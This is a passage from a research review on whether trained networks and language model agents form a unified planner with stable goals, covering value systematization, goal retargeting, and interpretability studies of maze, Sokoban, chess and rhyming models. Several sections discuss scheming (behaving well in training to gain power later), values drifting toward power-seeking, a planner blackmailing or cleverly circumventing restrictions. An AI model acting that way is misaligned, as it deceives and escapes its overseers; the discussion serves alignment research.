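Ruthenis offers several reasons why an agent would do better with one set of goals. The best known is that an agent whose goals shift with the situation can be exploited. Ruthenis gives no example, but the standard one is a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off.

Suppose an agent owns a toy and 20 coins. In the kitchen, it values a bottle of juice at 5 coins and the toy at 2. In the playroom, where a different mechanism activates its planner, it values the juice at 2 coins and the toy at 5. Its needs and knowledge are the same in both rooms, and it never opens the bottle. A trader offers to swap either item for the other, charging 2 coins each time.

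| Room | The agent gives | The agent gets | Gain by its values in that room | It now has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Toy and 2 coins | Juice | 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 | Juice and 18 coins |
| Playroom | Juice and 2 coins | Toy | 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 | Toy and 16 coins |

The agent has its toy back but has lost 4 coins. After five rounds it has the toy and no coins, which is worse than where it started by the values it holds in either room. An agent with the same exchange rate between juice and toys in both rooms would not have paid for both swaps.

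The arithmetic is correct, but the loss requires a trader who knows the agent's values in both rooms, meets it in both and profits from the difference. The agent must also keep moving between the rooms. If it met the trader only once, it would pay 2 coins for something it preferred at the time. Without a trader, an agent can still waste effort by undoing in one room what it did in the other, but the waste is limited to the work it repeats.

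The agent also doesn't need a single set of goals to avoid this loss. If its planner looks ahead from the kitchen, it will predict the second swap. By the values the agent has in the kitchen, the toy and 20 coins are worth 22, and the toy and 16 coins are worth 18, so it refuses the first trade. An agent that can't look ahead could remember what it has owned and refuse any trade that would return it to an earlier position with less money. It would then keep the juice and 18 coins, which is better than its starting point by its kitchen values. Or it could learn from a few losses to avoid the trader.

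Each of these policies stops the pump without changing the two exchange rates. Turner similarly did not think the theorems behind such arguments imply a single target that an agent pursues everywhere. He thinks of utility as a yardstick for particular trade-offs, such as ice cream against diamonds. The money pump gives an agent a good reason to fix inconsistencies that somebody is exploiting, but it is weak evidence that the agent will remove all of them.

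Another of Ruthenis's reasons is speed. A planner that had to go through a long list of contextual goals and settle their conflicts before acting would be slow, and in the meantime "someone might brain you with a club". But this delay arises only if the planner consults the whole list. Heuristics that act on their own are quick, as Ruthenis also says.

The best reason for an agent to unify its goals is that a few abstract goals can guide it where none of its familiar cues exist. A person who cares about everyone's welfare could make moral judgements in an alien civilisation, while a person who had only absorbed local customs could not. Turner answered that most of what people care about isn't like local customs. Goals such as "go home" and "make people happy" should work in many places without being unified first. An agent therefore gains less from unifying its goals if they are already general.

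### Values that become simpler

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a similar process that doesn't need a separate search. Ngo defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to science, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary moral intuitions and replaces most of them with a concern for total welfare.

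In his account, the pull towards simplicity, which favours replacing many values with one, competes with what he calls *conservatism*, which favours keeping the values the agent already has. Utilitarians put so much weight on simplicity that they have to accept conclusions most people reject. Neural network training is biased towards simple solutions, but it also changes a network's values only gradually, which is one source of conservatism.

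Ngo worries about what might replace an artificial agent's first values. If training had taught it curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources, it might come to treat all three as cases of gaining power over the world. Another agent might combine obedience and human morality into a goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which would be much less alarming. He thinks it is hard to predict which change would happen or to detect it. The change might happen only after deployment, when a new situation prompts the agent to think about what it wants.

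Values can also become narrower. If an agent that values acquiring resources is trained further in environments where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. Ngo calls this *value concretization*. He also expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because large networks have less need to save space. He acknowledges that the idea is very speculative. Most of his evidence is about human morality, and he points out that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food.

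Ruthenis, who had since moved away from the 2022 model, replied to Ngo that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to rewrite itself to value W, even if W neatly summarises all three. The agent might use W as a shortcut, but it should keep checking that the shortcut still serves X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the world economy because that helps them both, without coming to love the economy. People do sometimes forget what a shortcut was for, and Ruthenis attributed much of the apparent change in human values to this.

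Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to go back to. Somebody with a rule against lying and a rule against causing harm may have no settled view of what counts as a lie, or of which rule takes priority when they conflict. Working that out can change the rules. Ruthenis objected that such people do act in the end, so they can be described as adding up two utility functions. Ngo rejected this as a description of people who follow moral rules. They may think it right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever and wrong to push somebody in front of it, even though they believe it makes no moral difference whether they use a lever or their hands.

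Ngo's argument is the more convincing one about people. Adding up two fixed utility functions also assumes what the 2022 model was meant to explain, because an agent that always maximises the same sum already has one stable set of goals. But Ngo's reply shows only that an agent that thinks about its values will have to settle some conflicts. It could settle them one at a time, by adding exceptions to its rules, and never arrive at anything as simple as total welfare.

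### Giving a search a different target

If training does produce a general search with a target, engineers might be able to replace the target. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed that researchers find the network's own concept of what they want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". They would then find the network's internal search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. Wentworth expected researchers to have to repeat this during training, before the search was fully formed. He also thought the method was not yet robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

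*What's General-Purpose Search* uses "search" to mean breaking a problem into smaller ones and leaving details until later, rather than trying out plans one after another. Its example is planning a trip to the shops. Somebody with a full diary and plenty of shops nearby first finds a free hour, then picks whichever shop is closest to where they will be, and works out the exact route later.

The proposal depends on the network having a usable concept of the target. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that a network learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of human values might well be too vague to serve as the target.

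A takeover also depends on the planner's search being general enough to work equally well for a new goal. The researcher Rohin Shah doubted this in an exchange later included in *Highlights*. He argued that a network can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares ten, or even a million, most of the work is in generating those plans, and the process that generates them may suit only the old goal.

Wentworth answered that a search can generate its own shortcuts for each new goal. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough estimate of how far there is to go. The same method works for any destination. Another commenter pointed out that other shortcuts don't transfer so well. For example, a chess program's tables of won endgames would be useless if its goal became to keep as many pawns as possible. Shah eventually accepted that Wentworth's design was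 possible, but still expected trained systems to rely much more on specialised skills.

Wentworth's best evidence is that people can switch tasks. Over a couple of years, one colleague's job included building a prototype office, calming angry neighbours, and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. This is good evidence that people have a general planner, but Wentworth added that most people rely mostly on stored habits, and that a person whose search for plans always had the same goal would behave quite unlike a normal human.

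That remark points to a further assumption, that the search controls the agent. In the early stage of the 2022 model, heuristics set the search's target, interfere with the search as it runs, and override its results, so replacing the target would address only the first of these. Ruthenis saw this problem and suggested erasing the heuristics before connecting the search to a new target, though this would also erase the knowledge stored in them.

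*Searching for Goals* tested a small version of the proposal on a reinforcement learning agent in a toy environment. The agent had goal-dependent reflexes that the experimenter could at least partly redirect, but no long-range planning that could be redirected. An agent without a planner may therefore change course when someone edits its goal, so successful retargeting is not by itself evidence of a search.

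### Whether a goal is stored anywhere

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, deny that trained systems are likely to have a separate place for a goal. They criticize the argument that advanced AI would probably *scheme*, behaving well in training to gain power later. On this argument, far more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than would not, so training will probably produce a goal that leads to scheming.

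Belrose and Pope's main objection is that the same counting would imply that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, because far more functions do that than generalise, yet networks do generalise. Belrose later explained that their argument against stored goals was a fallback for readers who rejected counting functions but still wanted to count goals.

They argue against *goal realism*, the view that a system first has a goal and its behaviour follows from it. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that a system learns many context-dependent heuristics, which people may or may not find convenient to summarise as a goal. One of their arguments is that a system whose goal can be swapped for any other has to keep knowledge and methods that are useless for its present goal, while a specialised system can discard them. Engineers have also generally found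 it better to train a whole network for a task than to assemble it from reusable parts.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit internal objective may reveal little about what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes *N* plans for an operation, a classifier scores each by how likely it is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If *N* is small, the result is ordinary surgery with some extra caution. If *N* is enormous, the winner may be an odd plan that the classifier wrongly scores as safe, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. They do not expect the winner to be a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all its surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such a plan an extreme score.

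The example shows convincingly that a system can have a search and an objective without coherently pursuing that objective. But the example relies on a classifier that scores plans by their resemblance to past ones. A search of the kind Ruthenis describes would use a world model to predict each plan's consequences, and if it predicted that blackmail would prevent lawsuits, blackmail would score well. The example therefore doesn't show what a planner with a good world model would do.

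Jerry Fodor, whose idea of a central system began the debate about modules, later attacked the theory of natural selection, arguing that it can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, which are usually the same thing in the frog's surroundings. Belrose and Pope think his mistake was to assume that the frog must have one exact inner goal, since selection only had to produce frogs that snap at the right moments.

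This argument is persuasive about frogs in their usual ponds, but the two descriptions predict different behaviour when somebody throws in black pellets. Belrose and Pope accept that goals and behaviour can't diverge in every possible situation, and they list which learned patterns prevail in unfamiliar situations as a major open question. People who talk about hidden goals want to answer the same question.

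One commenter replied that compression, which helps to explain why networks generalise, could also produce a reusable planner. The commenter thought Belrose and Pope were probably mostly right about language models but wrong about people. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, 2025) finds technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in a model's internal states. These problems make it harder to settle the dispute by either method alone.

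The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, treats the question as one of degree. A system with *clean* goal-directedness keeps its goal in one place and pursues it with a separate engine of knowledge and reasoning, so changing the goal smoothly redirects the engine. In a *messy* system, the apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it may be impossible to separate the system's desires from its beliefs or abilities.

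Carlsmith places people somewhere between explicit reasoning and heuristics. They can reason about an unfamiliar task and often do it decently on the first attempt, but they also sometimes take a cookie just because they walked past the jar. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he expects variety to favour explicit reasoning and the need for speed to favour heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, though those instincts might fail in another market.

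His example of two applicants for a job on a factory farm shows how mess undermines the idea of a replaceable goal. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. They are equally strong and clever, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be gentle with the animals and distracted by horror. Bob's compassion affects both what he wants and what he can do. If an artificial system is like Bob, changing its goal may also change its skills.

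When Belrose and Pope attack the idea of a "goal slot", they quote Carlsmith's description of it, but he was describing an assumption that other people make and that he doubts himself. He disagrees with them about what follows, because people are messy and still seek power, so a messy system could be dangerous too. He thinks scheming may need a cleaner system than ordinary helpfulness does, because a schemer's good behaviour must depend on a calculation that it can later reverse. He says the distinction between clean and messy systems is not fully clear to him, since even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that have no goals.

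### A planner that stays on call

A system could fall between the messy set of heuristics and the single compiled goal if its shared planner, like Carruthers's practical reasoning module, never acquired fixed goals of its own. Each goal would come from a heuristic, a user or a passing circumstance, and would last only until the task ended.

An exchange under *Value Formation* suggests why such a system could last. A commenter asked why the separate planning episodes inside an agent wouldn't defend their own goals against compilation. Ruthenis answered that an episode that begins with "escape certain death" only looks for a way out and doesn't try to ensure that the agent will plan escapes in future. By the same reasoning, the episode wouldn't try to unify the agent's goals either. Nothing about the planner would make it take over unless training or reflection added unification as a goal.

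Ruthenis conceded in the same discussion that the drive to unify varies in strength, that compilation could stop at any point, and that some people prefer not to be coherent. He came to think that stopping early might be desirable, because an agent that finished compiling might turn its concern for people into something else.

Whether a system keeps learning may matter too. People keep learning, so a conclusion such as "what I really value is status" can become a habit that displaces the desires it came from. Ruthenis expects that in a network whose parameters no longer change, compiled values will remain mere thoughts, different in type from the heuristics learned in training. Such a network might reason its way to a unified goal during one task and start the next without it, unless it kept a record or developers trained it on the result.

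If the planner is taking over, the agent with the toy and the juice should move towards a single exchange rate between them as it gains experience and has longer to think, even when nobody is exploiting the difference. If the planner acts only when called on, the agent should keep choosing differently in the kitchen and the playroom, except where doing so has led to losses.

A planner without goals of its own can still be unsafe. While a goal is active, the planner's full ability serves that goal, so a heuristic for finishing tasks could lead it to find a very clever way around a restriction. Other heuristics might weigh against the plan, but only if something in it activates them. Similarly, someone terrified of spiders may agree to spend a night in an abandoned house because they didn't picture the inside, and feel no reluctance until they see a spider.

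## Searching trained networks for a planner, 2023–2026

Ruthenis, Turner, Belrose and Pope argued about what training would probably produce. Other researchers looked for a planner inside particular trained networks, first in ones that solved mazes, pushed boxes or played chess, and later in language models.

### Reading a plan and then changing it

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The search for a plan usually has three steps:

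1. Guess what information a plan would contain, such as where a box will go next, and train a *probe*, a small classifier, to read it from the activations.
2. Follow the probe's readings while the network works, to see whether a plan takes shape before the network acts.
3. Alter the activations so that they represent a different plan, and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

The last step matters most because a probe can succeed even when the network has no plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs well in advance, but the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that a network contains but never uses.

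### A planner for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and reward, without being given a planner or a model of the game. The network has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square, and runs through them three times before each move.

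Agents of this type were already known to solve more levels when given extra time before moving. That suggests planning, but a large set of heuristics might also benefit from extra time.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer was up, down, left, right or never. Their simplest probe used only the 32 numbers for that square, with one weight per number for each of the five answers. It did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have computed most of the information the probe used.

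When the probe's answers were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, much like a method called *parallel bidirectional search*. In one level, a direct route appeared first, but it was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. Bush and colleagues based the comparison with bidirectional search on examples they inspected by eye.

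They also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the readings became steadily better predictions of the agent's later actions. Early in training, versions of the agent with more readable plans also tended to gain more from the extra time.

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at a square at the start of the long one. A probe scores an answer by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, so adding the weights to the activations always raises the score. For example, with activations of 1 and 3 and weights of 2 and −1, the score is 2 − 3 = −1.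 After the addition, the activations are 3 and 2, and the score is 6 − 2 = 4. The intervention therefore always moves the probe's reading in the intended direction, but it may not change the agent's route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, over 200 levels of each kind.

| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
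|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance can push the agent off the short route. But the gap is still wide, especially in the third layer.

This is strong evidence for the existence claim. It also partly answers Hubinger and colleagues' doubt about whether training by small changes could ever produce a search procedure. It doesn't support generality, because the plans concern only squares and boxes.

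Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the same kind of network in more detail and often did not need probes. Each layer's memory consists of 32 *channels*, grids with one number per square, and some channels directly represent part of the plan. For example, one is active wherever a box will move right.

Small fixed patterns of weights extend these routes. If a box is going to move right off one square, one pattern activates the next square to the right, and other patterns extend routes around corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace them. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the more active one suppresses the other, as in Norman and Shallice's contention scheduling.

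Taufeeque and colleagues tested their account by erasing what the channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing this from the 59 channels that held routes cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing it from the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. They also made the patterns that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the agent, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level. An account that makes such a change possible is probably close to the truth. Extra time helped the network only modestly, raising its solve rate by 4.7 per cent when it processed the first view of the board ten times.

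They conclude that agents containing a mesa-optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues defined it in 2019, do exist. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the channels do not represent this penalty. The network takes shorter routes only because they link up sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The network clearly contains a search, but it is less clear whether it also represents an objective explicitly, as the definition requires. The target squares start routes off, but nothing separate scores the finished plans.

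Within the game, the control claim is nearly true. Altering the channels for box and agent movement changed the next move as intended 88.1 per cent of the time. Neither study can support the unity claim, because an agent trained on one task has no other task in which its goals could differ.

### Cheese or the corner

Training on a single task can be consistent with two different goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. This agent is a real counterpart of the one that could have learned to seek either doors or red things.

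The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the two. Always guessing that it would choose the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, cutting the errors by more than a third. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after allowing for walking distance.

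That detail counts against the unity claim. An agent that weighed cheese against the effort of reaching it should respond to the length of the path, but this one seems to respond to cheese that is nearby on the screen, even behind a wall. Mini and colleagues call its pursuit of cheese "perceptually activated", much as shard theory would predict. (Turner co-wrote the paper.) The pattern mostly held in more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different positions. But an agent with one fixed trade-off and a crude estimate of distance would behave similarly.

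About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels mark where the cheese is. The researchers replaced those channels' activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, and the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the figure was 11 per cent. Raising one of the 32,768 activations in that layer often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered it more effectively, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

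The researchers found where the network represents the cheese, but they did not find a process that compares routes to it. An agent that runs on reflexes can also change course when someone edits its goal, so this evidence does not show that the agent plans.

### Look-ahead in chess, and what overrides it

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate.

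Their main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its activations for one square, and pasted them into a run on the original position. If the output changed a lot, that square had held information the network needed. The square where the rook would land two moves later was unusually important. Patching the corresponding square in each puzzle in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 per cent to 13. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle that was not involved in these moves or in the alteration reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

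One component of the network often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the first, where it was needed to choose the immediate move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

This gives some support to the existence claim, though following one good line of play takes less planning than comparing several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the same network considers alternative lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, although this behavior varies greatly with the position.

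In the most informative follow-up, which concerns control, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, including some checkmates in two, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, by the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used. The network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move in 97 per cent of cases.

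The lost moves were mostly sacrifices, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network replaced them with quiet ones. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. The training method didn't cause these errors, since the search that supplies the network with its training targets strongly favours the right move in these positions.

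The steering result is slightly ambiguous. In a more general set of puzzles, the same steering also led the network to solve about a third of those that no layer had got right, so it must do more than recover moves the network had already found. Puzzles also tend to reward aggressive play. But the evidence that look-ahead is active, and that the right move disappears in the late layers, doesn't depend on the steering.

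This network contains something like a planner, but the planner doesn't always choose the move. The network sometimes makes the same mistake as a human player who calculates a winning sacrifice and then plays safe. Someone who assumed that the look-ahead controlled the output would have mispredicted the network's move in thousands of positions.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces text one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. To write a rhyming couplet, it could improvise until the last word or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the first study of this question, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's activations at the end of the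 first line already represented "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by those two effects. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, it also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was. Only backward planning resembles means-end reasoning, in which the goal affects the steps towards it.

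Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose the right article reliably. Suppressing its representation of the coming noun made "an" less likely, and boosting that representation in the middle-sized models corrected many of their mistakes.

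The same models planned much less in couplets. Near the end of the second line, the larger models used the end of the first line to find the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen substituted a different rhyme sound, the larger models often switched to it, but the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not help set it up.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had each model fill the gap. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now indicated that there was a rhyme. After the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, its lines led to the new rhyme about as well. I find no direct conflict in the data:

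 in Hanna and Ameisen's comparisons, the first line or the steering always supplied a rhyme, which could have hidden any help from the words in between.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) best illustrates why a plan that can be read from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models studied, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, because they kept using the last word of the first line directly.

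Maar and colleagues could steer every model at that last word, but only a few at the line break. Steering at the last word may just change which word the model has to rhyme with, which is closer to changing the task than changing a plan.

Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming is means-end reasoning on a tiny scale, so these studies modestly support the existence claim. They are also evidence against generality, at least in models of this size. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions rely on different components, and Hanna and Ameisen describe "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of one unified mechanism. However, planning increased with model size in both studies, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any tested here.

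### Sums without a method, and learning when to reason

A model can be competent across a whole subject without using one general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68 in a single step. They found that individual units in the network respond to simple patterns, and each slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit. For example, one unit responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and enough such units together single out 158. They found no equivalent of the column method that children learn.

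About 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to answer correctly, and the researchers could classify 91 per cent of the most important ones as heuristics of this kind. Roughly 45 per cent of the important units for each operation, such as addition, were not important for the other three. Arithmetic isn't planning, so the result doesn't count against the existence claim. But it is a reason to be cautious about inferring a general method from behaviour, because a model that can do nearly any small sum looks from the outside as if it uses one method for all of them. The study also provides little evidence about models that write out their working.

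In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the further training that turns a base model into a *thinking model* adds new abilities or teaches the model when to use those it already has. Developers do this training either by rewarding correct answers or by having the model imitate another model's written reasoning.

The researchers first sorted the sentences in the thinking models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's activations that made it produce that kind of step. They then had the base model generate the answers. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the thinking model's activations to choose which kind of step to trigger.

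On mathematics problems, this hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and the thinking model when the thinking model was trained by reward, but only 11 per cent when it was trained by imitation. One 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5 per cent on school-level problems, its reward-trained version scored 97.2, and the hybrid scored 95.5. The imitation-trained version of the same base model scored 97.6 per cent, but its hybrid scored only 78.4.

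In the reward-trained models, the hybrid altered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Triggering a random kind of step reduced the recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent in the two models tested, so the choice of step matters. The paper's title therefore fits training by reward much better than training by imitation, which seems to add new ways of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to capture what imitation taught.

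The reward-trained models look rather like a collection of situation-triggered mechanisms with learned arbitration. That would weaken the control claim if the arbitration were a set of simple cues. But the hybrid gets its timing from the thinking model, which runs alongside it throughout, and the experiment doesn't show how that model sets the timing, so a planner could be choosing the steps. The tests also covered only mathematics, where every problem has the same aim of a correct answer, so they provide no evidence about unity.

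## Whether language model agents keep one set of goals across situations, 2025–2026

The networks that pushed boxes, found cheese or solved chess puzzles each did only one task, so they could not show whether a system keeps the same goals when its circumstances change. A *language model agent*, a language model that takes actions in steps to complete a task, is better suited to testing this because the same model can repair software and then plan a holiday. Its instructions usually set its goal, which makes it look like a single planner shared across tasks. But training may also have given the model goals of its own, which might appear in every task or only in some.

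### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, could reach a goal square in a grid by moving one step at a time. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 300 grids and compared its moves with those of a search program that finds the shortest route.

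Every move the agent made on open grids was one of the best available, but on the most maze-like grids only 66.6 per cent were. We can infer little about the agent's goals from this drop, because an agent that is trying to reach the square but can't work out the way will also wander.

The researchers therefore rotated the grids by a quarter turn, reflected them, exchanged rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal, all of which left the grids equally difficult. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance. If the agent had a habit like that of the maze agent, which sometimes went to the top-right corner instead of the cheese, it should have found some of these versions harder than others.

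In another set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. This looks like means-end reasoning with one intermediate step, but a model trained on many descriptions of games might fetch keys whether or not they are useful, just as Papineau's primate might shake the tree because it has come to want apples for their own sake.

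Arghal and colleagues tested this by removing the door and leaving the key. The agent was shown the whole grid, so it had the information that there was nothing to unlock. It reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs but still picked up the key in 17 per cent. Fewer than 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key, though random errors would often go that way too.

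They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, a clear preference if it would otherwise have chosen evenly between the routes. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent on matching grids without a key.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the instructions competed with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, and that the model did not always suppress them. This is plausible, and such an association would closely resemble a shard. A more mundane possibility is that the agent's instructions suggested that keys mattered by explaining the symbols for keys and doors. In that case the agent had only one goal and a mistaken belief about how to reach it.

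Telling the agent that the key opens nothing would help separate the two explanations, because a mistaken belief should then disappear but a trained attraction should persist, like a rat's habit of pressing a lever after the food has lost its value. Researchers could also describe the same grid as a warehouse instead of a game. If the key became less attractive even though the task and the length of the detour were unchanged, that would count against the unity claim. The existing results are also consistent with one fixed aim, such as "reach the goal, and pick up keys when the detour is short".

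### Bad moves and blurred maps

An agent may also move badly because it has misread the grid. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. The better probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time. It was poor at finding walls, but its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

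The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had decoded. Of the agent's moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the decoded map, so more than half of the mistakes may have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a competing goal. Some of that agreement must be chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good on open ground, and many mistakes would look correct even on a wrong map. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, which suggests that the model used information the probe missed.

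Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 per cent from activations recorded afterwards. The probe predicted longer plans better from the earlier activations, but even then it got all of the next five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

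As in the rhyming studies, reading this information was easier than using it to change behaviour. When the researchers swapped in activations from a different grid, the agent's moves changed only if they swapped every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The probes therefore support the view that the model represents its surroundings and part of a plan, but they don't show that it uses this information to choose its moves.

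### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that scatter

A common worry about advanced AI is that a machine told to make paperclips would cover the Earth with paperclip factories. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this story assumes the machine is *supercoherent* as well as intelligent, meaning it pursues one wrong goal in everything it does. People are also intelligent, but they are often "a hot mess" whose aims conflict and change.

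Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tried to measure which kind of failure is more typical of language models. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

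$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always chooses B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance from the right answer is 1 + 1 = 2. The model's answers never vary, so all the error is bias and error-incoherence is 0.

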